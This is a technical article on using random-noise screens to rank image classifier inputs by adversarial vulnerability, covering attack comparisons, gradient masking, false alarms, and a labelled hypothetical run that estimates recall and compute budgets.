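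Rossolini compared six attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images and four pretrained networks. The first three were the one-step fast gradient sign method, PGD with 5 steps and PGD with 20 steps. The fourth, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones. The fifth, PGN, adds noise at each step and favours regions where the loss changes smoothly. The sixth, DN, is Rossolini's own attack and searches for directions surrounded by many errors. In each of its ten steps, DN averages the gradients at ten noisy points, most of them drawn around the current attack direction, and moves along the average.

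The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with a maximum change of 8/255. The middle column uses the fourth root of the number of dimensions, about 20 for ImageNet, as a reference value for κ.

| Attack | Success rate of the attack itself | Average error rate at κ ≈ 20 | κ at which the average error rate reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| One-step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
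| PGN | 100% | 8.0% | 52 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |

PGD succeeded on every image, but noise biased moderately towards its directions caused errors on only about 3% of noisy copies. The one-step method had the lowest success rate but the second-highest error rate under this noise. Results were similar for the other networks, though the transformer ViT-B had lower error rates. The gap between attack success and error rate under noise narrowed when the attack was allowed a larger change. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit of 1.0, one version of DN succeeded on 95% of images, and noise biased towards its directions caused a 43% error rate at the reference κ, which is about 7 for CIFAR-10.

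Rossolini concludes that PGD mostly exploits very narrow regions of error. Under the flat-boundary formula, PGD's low error rates could instead come from a poorly aimed direction, without any narrow region. For a given image and limit, *D* and *s* are the same for every attack, so attacks can differ only in *c*. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, and its final direction may be far from the shortest way to the boundary. The one-step method follows the gradient at the clean image, which is probably closer to that shortest way.

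The reference value of κ ≈ 20 can also mislead. A flip depends on how far the noise moves an image in one direction, and purely random noise would move it 20 noise scales in a chosen direction about once in 10⁸⁶ draws. An error rate of 18% at κ ≈ 20 is therefore compatible with a flip rate of practically zero. Rossolini describes the value as statistically plausible because a shift of 20 noise scales is small next to the total length of the noise, about 388 noise scales on ImageNet, but that length combines movement in all directions.

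Rossolini ranked images by their error rates under random noise and again at higher values of κ, using DN's directions. The correlation between the rankings fell sharply as κ rose, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and in both norms, although it was still fairly high at the reference value. If every boundary were flat and every attack equally well aimed, κ would not change the order of the images. However, some of the fall probably comes from ties. With 256 copies of each image, most images with flip rates far below 0.4% tie at zero under random noise. If 80% of the images tied at zero and then spread out at a higher κ, the correlation could not exceed 0.70 even if no pair of images changed places.

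The same study found that at κ = 5, the images with error rates near 100% were mainly those with low softmax confidence. High-confidence images had error rates near zero, even when an ordinary attack could make the network misclassify them. At κ = 50, many high-confidence images also had high error rates. At low κ, noise therefore largely gives the same information as the confidence score, which takes only one forward pass, and both can miss a confidently classified image with a misclassified input nearby.

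### How training changes the link

Training can move the flip rate and the boundary distance by different amounts. When Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula, they found that training on Gaussian noise and training on attacks each increased both an image's boundary distance and the noise scale at which 1% of its copies flip, on average. Noise training had more effect on the noise scale, and attack training on the distance.

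A noise screen therefore makes a model trained on noise look more robust than it is. Suppose noise training triples the noise scale an image tolerates, from 0.1 to 0.3, but only doubles its boundary distance, from 0.23 to 0.46. The flat-boundary formula then gives a distance of 0.70, about 50% more than the true one. For a model trained on attacks, the formula tends to give distances that are too short. These errors matter most when comparing models or applying one flip-rate threshold to several of them. Within a single model, the ranking changes only if training affected some inputs more than others.

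The PRBench benchmark of Zhang and colleagues covers 229 models, trained by 13 methods on seven datasets. In most cases, training on attacks improved tolerance to noise more than methods designed for that purpose did. The noise-based methods kept more of the accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero under strong attacks. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for a large vision transformer, ViT-L, and for a ResNet-18 trained by two methods made for noise:

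| Network and training | Noisy copies still correct, half-width 0.12 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ordinary | 88.1% | 0.7% |
| ViT-L, on uniform noise | 90.9% | 1.4% |
| ViT-L, on PGD attacks | 97.5% | 45.2% |
| ResNet-18, on the worst of 20 noisy copies (CVaR) | 68.3% | 33.5% |
| ResNet-18, on attacks surrounded by other errors (AT-PR) | 95.5% | 46.5% |

Differences in architecture can make the ranking as misleading as differences in training can. The ordinary ViT-L stays correct on 88% of noisy copies and the ordinary ResNet-18 on 47%, but PGD defeats both almost completely.

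*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) seems to contradict the benchmark, because noise training greatly protected the network. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million generated images of curves to recognize whether a curve crosses itself. A PGD attack of Euclidean length 0.15 cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Training with pixel noise made the attack more than 90% less effective.

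The size of the attack relative to the training noise can explain the difference. Kindermans and Staats trained with a noise scale of 0.08, so their attack was about two noise scales long. In PRBench, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 was 96 noise scales long. If a network makes few errors under noise and its boundaries are roughly flat, they should be at least two or three noise scales away, which is enough to stop the first attack but not the second.

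Noise can also make a model look worse than it is. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. Under Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When "pepper" noise corrupted a random fifth of the pixels, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The trained network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who can change a pixel by at most 0.3 can't turn any black pixel white. Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.3 pushes almost 5% of black pixels past the threshold, which puts about 29 white specks on a digit with 600 black pixels. A user can recognize this case because uniform noise causes few flips until its half-width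 passes a certain value, and many more after that.

Flip rates from training images are misleading because a network can resist noise much better on images it has trained on. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with a noise scale of 0.15. With the same noise, it correctly classified 99.9% of training images and 77.5% of test images. Attacks show a similar gap. In PRBench, the ResNet-18 trained on PGD withstood 20-step PGD on about 74% of its training images and 49% of its test images. A screen should therefore use inputs that the network has not trained on.

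### Attacks that don't resemble noise

The flip rate under noise spread over all the pixels is a poor guide to how vulnerable an image is to an attacker who changes only a few of them. Two CIFAR-10 images that are both 0.5 from a flat boundary have the same flip rate. Suppose the first image's boundary depends equally on 30 of the 3,072 values, and the second's depends equally on all of them. Changing three relevant values by 1 moves the first image 3/√30 = 0.55, enough to cross the boundary. If those values belong to the same pixel, this is a one-pixel attack. The second image needs 28 such changes, or about ten pixels.

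Besides the one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, *SparseFool* (2018) shows attacks that change a few pixels in images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It describes the sparsest changes as either imperceptible or small enough to ignore. Adding noise to one region at a time matches these attacks and patch attacks more closely than adding noise to the whole image.

Changes in lighting and weather can reverse the ranking of models. Ford and colleagues tested three networks on altered CIFAR-10 images. One was trained normally, one on adversarial examples, and one on images with Gaussian noise of scale up to 0.1.

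| Accuracy on altered images | Ordinary | Trained on attacks | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, average over five strengths | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Fog, strongest | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Low contrast, strongest | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

The noise-trained network was the best of the three under noise and the worst in fog and at low contrast. A user who ranked these networks by flip rate would choose the worst one for a camera in fog.

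Rotating or shifting an image can move it a long way in Euclidean distance, even when a person barely notices the change. In an extreme case, shifting a picture of alternating black and white columns sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that change has a length of 55, ten times that of noise with a scale of 0.1, and noise almost never resembles it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends testing random rotations and translations separately when a defence is supposed to work in general. With little modification, the screen can apply random rotations and shifts instead of noise, count how many change the label, and rank the inputs by that count.

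### False alarms

Strong noise can flag inputs whose classification no permitted attack could change. Suppose the attacker's changes have a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5, and the screen uses a noise scale of 0.4. An input with a flat boundary at distance 0.8 flips on 2.3% of its noisy copies and may rank near the top, but the attacker can't reach its boundary. A flat boundary within the attacker's range would give a flip rate of at least Φ(−0.5/0.4), or 10.6%. A user can calculate this threshold before running the screen and treat anything well below it as a probable false alarm. Some of these inputs may still be vulnerable, because a boundary that curves away from the input gives a lower flip rate than a flat one at the same distance.

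Other inputs are close to the boundary because they are ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. If "dog" and "cherry" have nearly equal logits, a little noise will switch the label back and forth. The input is vulnerable by the screen's definition, but the change of label is hardly a mistake, since a person might accept either one.

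Their experiment with curves suggests how common such cases may be. They could compute the true class of any curve, so they could estimate how far it was from the true boundary, where its class would change. About 53% of the images the network misclassified were extremely close to this boundary, compared with 6% of all images. Attacks on the ordinary network succeeded on easy and difficult images alike, but after training with noise, the images that attacks could still break were mostly close to the true boundary. In a model trained this way, the top of the screen's list may consist mainly of images that people also find difficult.

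Wrong labels in the dataset distort the ranking in two ways. If the classifier agrees with a wrong label, the image counts as correctly classified, and noise may flip it to its true class. If the classifier predicts the true class instead, the image counts as misclassified and the screen leaves it out. Checking the top few dozen inputs and the classes their noisy copies flip to will catch many ambiguous and mislabelled cases.

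The format in which the noisy copies reach the classifier can also cause false alarms. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on very noisy images. The network classified 57% of them correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% when the same kind of images were read from compressed JPEG files, although a person could hardly tell the two versions apart. Anyone screening a remote service should therefore send the copies in a lossless format. Some classifiers also contain randomness and can change their answer when no noise is added. Submitting the clean input several times measures this baseline flip rate, which can then be subtracted from the flip rate of the noisy copies.

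### When the gradient attack is wrong instead

Sometimes the noise screen and a gradient attack disagree because the attack has failed. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains this with a thought experiment. An image classifier normally gives probabilities, which shift slightly when the image is changed slightly, so an attacker can work out which way to change it. If the classifier gives only the name of the most likely class, a tiny change usually has no effect, and the gradient is zero. But the classifier still mislabels every image that it mislabelled before. Hiding or spoiling the gradient in this way is called gradient masking.

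Rounding each pixel value to one of 16 levels during preprocessing has the same effect. The steps are 0.067 apart and the output is constant between them, so PGD gets a gradient of zero and doesn't change the image. The measured survival rate would be 100%. Noise with a scale of 0.1 easily crosses the steps, so roughly 2% of the noisy copies of an image 0.2 from a flat boundary would still change class.

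In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a classifier's gradients can become unreliable. Steps such as rounding make gradients disappear or give wrong values. Random steps inside the classifier make the gradient different each time. Very long chains of computation can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The paper examines nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and finds that seven relied on one of these effects. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. For rounding and similar steps, the attack runs the classifier normally but computes the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged.

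Noise can reveal such failures without a special attack. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that were already known to rely on spoiled gradients, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and randomly resizing the image. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, while an ordinary network trained on noise did much better. Ford and colleagues argue that the defences' inventors could have found the problem with the same test.

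However, this test can wrongly pass or fail a defence. Networks trained on noise pass it without gaining much protection from strong attacks. The MNIST network with the pixel threshold fails it, even though it does resist attacks that change each pixel only slightly. Poor results under noise are therefore a reason to check a defence more closely, but good results don't prove that it works.

Comparing random search with a gradient attack on individual inputs gives stronger evidence. A gradient attack has more information, so it should find an error wherever random search does. Carlini and colleagues advise treating any exception as a sign that the gradient attack needs fixing. They suggest trying at least 10,000 noise vectors of the permitted size on each input, or a few hundred thousand on about a hundred inputs. They also recommend comparing the results input by input, because an attack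 can do better on average and still fail on a particular group of inputs.

An input flipped by noise can reveal a faulty attack only if the attack and the noise have the same limit. A noise screen usually adds much larger changes than the attacker may make, so a flipped copy doesn't show that an attack limited to 8/255 has missed an error. If uniform noise of half-width 44/255 flips an input, the user can test the attack by running PGD with a maximum change of 44/255. If PGD finds no error, something is wrong with the attack, because the flipped copy is an error within its limit.

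Finding no flips is much less informative. At a half-width of 8/255, 10,000 draws have at least an even chance of crossing a flat boundary only if it is within 0.069 of the input. With 300,000 draws, this distance increases to only 0.083. Random search at the usual attack limits can therefore miss a broken attack on most inputs. Using stronger noise and raising the attack limit to match makes the test more sensitive.

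PRBench contains a probable example of a misleading attack. Ten-step PGD reduced the CVaR-trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 41.8%, and twenty steps reduced it to 33.5%. A drop this large suggests that PGD had not finished its search after ten steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack, also with 20 steps, reduced the accuracy to 0%. The network's flip rates gave little sign of unusual robustness, since it classified noisy copies of inputs at half-width 0.12 correctly slightly less often than the network trained on plain uniform noise did.

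These mistakes continued after the guidelines appeared. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites later work which found that the robustness of 13 newer defences had again been overstated. It proposes six automatic checks. One adds random noise to the input, drawing 100 points within a distance of 0.001, and measures how much the loss changes. An average change of 10% or more suggests that the gradient is too erratic to follow. Another check looks for gradients that are zero or impossible to compute.

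Pintor and colleagues also found a programming error that could make noise appear more effective than an attack. The PGD implementations in four widely used software libraries returned the last point of the search, even if the classifier got that point right and an earlier one wrong. Before concluding that a network masks its gradients, a user can rule out this error by saving every point the attack visits and checking whether any of them changed the label.

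## A full run: screen, attack, and check for misses

The following run of a noise screen is a hypothetical example. The amount of compute is calculated, but all the counts of flips and successful attacks are invented.

The owner of an image classifier has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that the model classifies correctly and was not trained on. An image counts as vulnerable if a change of Euclidean length 0.25 or less changes the model's prediction. The owner plans to attack 1,000 images with 100 steps of PGD, which takes 300 forward-pass equivalents per image.

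### Pilot and screen

The pilot uses 100 random images and 50 copies of each at every half-width.

| Half-width | Images that flip at least once | Flips of the tenth most sensitive image, out of 50 | Largest class's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| 16/255 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| 32/255 | 3 | 0 | 12% |
| 64/255 | 19 | 2 | 14% |
| 128/255 | 58 | 10 | 37% |

At 32/255 nearly all the images tie at zero. At 128/255 the predictions have begun to collapse onto one class, which gets more than a third of the labels. The owner chooses 64/255, which puts a flat boundary at distance 0.25 about 1.7 noise scales away. The pilot takes 25,000 forward passes.

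Before the attack, the owner also decides to rank the images by flip rate and break ties with the margin-spread score. Running 50 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 images takes 500,000 forward passes. About 1,900 images flip at least once, and the owner attacks the 1,000 that rank highest.

### Attacking the top of the list

The owner attacks the images in rank order, in batches of 100. The attack succeeds on 98 images in the first batch, 79 in the fifth and 28 in the tenth, for a total of 700 across all batches.

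Stopping each attack as soon as the label changes saves computation without changing the result. If 550 images change class within 20 steps, only the other 450 need the remaining 80 steps, so the total is at most 168,000 forward-pass equivalents instead of 300,000. The budget below uses the full 300,000.

Published methods differ on which images should get extra steps. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) drops images that seem hard to attack and uses the steps on the rest. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which studies attacks that hide people from an object detector, sorts images into three levels of predicted difficulty and gives the hardest the most steps. Dropping hard images probably finds more vulnerable ones per step, but it doesn't show that the dropped images are safe. A fair estimate of what the screen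 missed requires the same attack on listed and unlisted images.

That attack also has to be strong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained vision networks with PGD at 10 and 200 steps. One, ViT-B/16, classified 60.1% of images correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. A 10-step check would have marked most of the vulnerable images as safe. A weak attack can also make a screen look better than it is if the images that are hard to attack are also the ones that noise misses.

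Huang and colleagues use the short attack to decide which networks should get the long one. For each image, they measure how much further the 10-step attack lowers the margin than a single step does, relative to the drop that the gradient predicts. A large difference suggests that more steps would do more damage. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points between the short and long attacks, and the 11 networks with the largest differences were all among them. Picking 11 networks by their survival under the short attack caught only five of the 17, and picking at random would catch four or five. The short attack took 2.15 GPU-hours for all 42 networks, and the long one took 41.03.

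*Auto-ART* (2026) also screens whole models, in about 12 GPU-seconds each instead of 360. Its quick score ranked 42 of the 45 pairs among ten models in the same order as the full attack.

### The budget and the break-even point

These totals leave out the pilot and the check for misses:

| Plan | Ranking | Attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack all 10,000 images | 0 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
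| Noise, then the top 1,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| Margin, then the top 1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 310,000 |
| 1,000 random images | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

With *n* images, *k* of them attacked, *N* noisy copies each and *C* units per attack, the screen takes *nN* + *kC* and attacking everything takes *nC*. The screen is therefore cheaper only if

*N* < *C*(1 − *k*/*n*)

Here that limit is 300 × 0.9 = 270 copies. It is a generous limit, because the screen misses some images that attacking everything would break. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, describe the underlying problem as a paradox, since sampling around inputs to find the weak ones already uses up the testing budget. They rank inputs with indicators that need no sampling, such as the size of the gradient, and run the search only on the top *k*.

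Ranking by margin is much harder to beat than attacking everything. It takes 490,000 fewer passes than ranking by noise, enough to attack another 1,633 images. Noise is therefore the better screen only if its top 1,000 images include more vulnerable ones than the top 2,633 by margin. If about 970 images were vulnerable and the margin worked as well as on the ten Euclidean networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, finding 95% of the vulnerable images would take between 1,400 and 2,900 attacks. For eight of the ten networks, 2,633 would be enough.

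Noise screening compares better when each attack takes more compute. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several attacks under three nested budgets, the smallest of which allows 4,000 queries per image. They count a forward pass and a backward pass as one query each. If half the queries are backward passes, and each takes as much compute as two forward passes, 4,000 queries equal about 6,000 forward passes. The 490,000 passes saved by using the margin would then cover only 82 more attacks, so the noise list would have to beat the margin's top 1,082. The break-even against attacking every image would rise to 5,400 copies.

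Attacking random images can also find more vulnerable ones than the noise plan if vulnerable images are common. With the 800,000 units of the noise plan, the owner could attack 2,667 random images. If more than 37.5% of all images are vulnerable, these attacks should find more than 1,000 of them, which is more than any list of 1,000 images can contain. The share of vulnerable images is above 37.5% for nine of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested at a maximum change of 8/255.

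### Estimating what the screen missed

The attacks on the listed images give no information about the other 9,000, so the owner attacks a random 200 of them too, which takes another 60,000 units. The sample must come from all 9,000 because the next 200 in the ranking would include too many vulnerable images to represent the group.

Suppose six of the 200 attacks succeed. That is 3%, which suggests 270 vulnerable images among the 9,000. The estimated recall at 1,000 is

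700 / (700 + 9,000 × 6/200) = 700/970 = 72%

Lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence face the same problem, and Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways to calculate an interval for recall. The usual normal approximation did badly when few relevant documents lay outside the selected set. The method he recommends works as follows for this run:

1. Draw a possible miss rate from a beta distribution with parameters 6.5 and 194.5, which are the counts of successes and failures plus one half each.
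2. Use that rate to draw a number of vulnerable images among the 8,800 that nobody has attacked, and add the six already found.
3. Calculate the recall with that number of misses.
4. Repeat 40,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The number of missed images then lies between about 115 and 545, and the recall between 56% and 86%. If the check ran four times as many attacks with the same success rate, the recall interval would narrow to about 65% to 79%, but the check would take 240,000 units.

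If none of the 200 attacks succeeds, the formula gives a recall of 100%, but the screen may still have missed up to about 134 images, because the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. The recall could then be as low as 84%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to check fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. Small samples also make the recall estimate too high on average. In one of his examples, the true recall was 25% and the average estimate was 31%.

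Recall may also be low because the list is too short. In the 19 CIFAR-10 networks mentioned above, between 27% and 55% of the correctly classified images were vulnerable at 8/255. On 10,000 such images, even a perfect ranking would have a recall at 1,000 of only 18% to 38%, so it helps to report the best possible recall next to the measured one.

The owner can improve the check by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 100 of the 200 attacks go to ranks 1,001 to 3,000 and succeed ten times, and the other 100 go to the remaining 7,000 images and succeed once. The estimate is still 200 + 70 = 270 misses, but its standard error falls from about 107 images to about 91.

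### Comparing the list with the margin and with chance

The owner can estimate how a margin ranking would have done without running more attacks. The owner already knows which images on the noise list are vulnerable, and each successful attack in the random sample of 200 represents 45 unselected images. Suppose that the top 1,000 images by margin include 560 of the 700 vulnerable images on the noise list and two of the six found in the random sample. The margin's top 1,000 then contains about 560 + 2 × 45 = 650 vulnerable images, compared with about 97 in a random 1,000.

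So noise gives the better list of 1,000, but it uses far more computation. To compare the two methods at equal computation, the owner has to look at the top 2,633 images by margin. If these include 665 of the 700 and four of the six, the estimate is 845 vulnerable images, compared with 700 for noise and about 259 for attacks on 2,667 random images. That estimate has a standard error of about 90, so the margin probably finds more than noise, but not certainly. With an attack that takes 6,000 units per image, the margin's list would grow only to 1,082, and noise might well find more.

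Attacking every image once, on a small model, would settle the comparison without sampling error. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for combinations of image and text corruptions. It evaluated all 1,296 combinations for each of four tasks and identified those for which no other combination did more damage while keeping the input closer to the original. It then tracked how many of these a search had found after each evaluation. The search had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of the combinations to find them all. Plotting the number of vulnerable images found against total computation is the fairest way to compare two screens.

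### Stopping early

Some testing tools set the number of samples during the run. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy under combined corruptions in batches of 100 inputs and stops when recent estimates differ by less than half a percentage point. The tool already avoided 58% of the forward passes by predicting some results instead of measuring them, and early stopping raised this to between 62% and 83% on four of five tasks.

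Stopping the check once the estimates are stable suits average accuracy but is risky for rare events. If 1% of the unselected images are vulnerable, three consecutive batches of 50 attacks will find none of them 22% of the time. The estimates would stay at zero and the check would stop, so the owner should fix the size of the check in advance.

Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, alter a stand-in model at random many times and look for inputs whose labels often change. After each altered model, a sequential test decides separately for each input whether to select it, discard it or try it on another model. To set the maximum number of models, they first run the test on a small random subset of inputs until it has decided 90% of them. They discard any input still undecided at the maximum, so a check for misses would have to include those inputs.

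The same test would save few copies in this noise screen. If it had to distinguish a flip rate of 6% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of each kind of error, it would discard an image only after 57 copies without a flip, and every image here gets only 50. It would select an image early if two of the first 14 copies flipped, but this happens for few images.

### When to change the plan

| Result | Action |
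|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 images flip | Increase the half-width |
| One class gains a large share of the labels | Reduce the half-width |
| Flip rates vary widely, but two halves of the copies give very different lists | Add copies |
| The two halves agree, but recall is well below the best possible | Change the score |
| The last batch still has many successes | Attack further down the list |
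| The margin finds as many for the same total computation | Abandon the screen and rank by margin |
| Random attacks would find as many for the same total computation | Abandon ranking |

In the example, attacks succeeded on 28% of the last batch, but on only about 3% of the whole unselected group. So the next few hundred images are worth attacking, whichever score the owner uses next time.

If the score has to change, the owner can use the misses from the check to choose a better one. Misses with small margins are a reason to use the plain margin, and misses with large margins that fall steeply are a reason to use the margin-spread score or the margin divided by the gradient length. The owner then needs a new random sample to estimate recall, since the old one would make the new score look better than it is.

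### What to report

A reader can't interpret the 700 successes without knowing how the owner chose the images. For this run, a sufficient report could read:

We made 50 separate noisy copies of each of 10,000 correctly classified test images, adding uniform noise of half-width 64/255 without clipping. We ranked the images by flip rate and broke ties by margin spread. PGD with 100 steps, one random start and a Euclidean limit of 0.25 succeeded on 700 of the top 1,000 images and on 6 of 200 drawn at random from the other 9,000. From these results, we estimate that the top 1,000 contained 72% of the images vulnerable to this attack (95% interval 56% to 86%). The pilot, screen, attacks and check took 885,000 forward-pass equivalents.

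The report should also include the step size and whether the owner changed any setting after seeing attack results. Results at several limits are better than results at one. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in a Euclidean ranking when the limit changed. They used attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, so one run gives results at every limit.

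The attack failed on only 30% of the 1,000 screened images, but the owner chose those images because they seemed vulnerable, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole set. To correct for this, the owner counts each successful attack on the screened images once and each one in the check 45 times, which gives 970 vulnerable images out of 10,000. The model therefore resists the attack on about 90% of the images it classifies correctly, with an interval of 88% to 92%. If it classifies 92% of clean images correctly, its accuracy under attack is about 83%.

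A random subset needs no such correction. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports attacks on a fixed, uniformly drawn quarter of the test images, with 40 steps instead of the usual 100. The smaller sample adds only random error, but the shorter attack misses some borderline images, as the paper notes, so the model looks more robust than it is.

Ngnawé and colleagues attack a few hundred random images, find the margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on those images, and apply it to the whole test set to estimate its robust accuracy. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most of their networks. But using only the attack success rate on 300 random images would give an average error of about 2.3 points for a model with 60% robust accuracy, so the margin may add little. The estimates were inaccurate for the two networks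 whose margins ranked images poorly.
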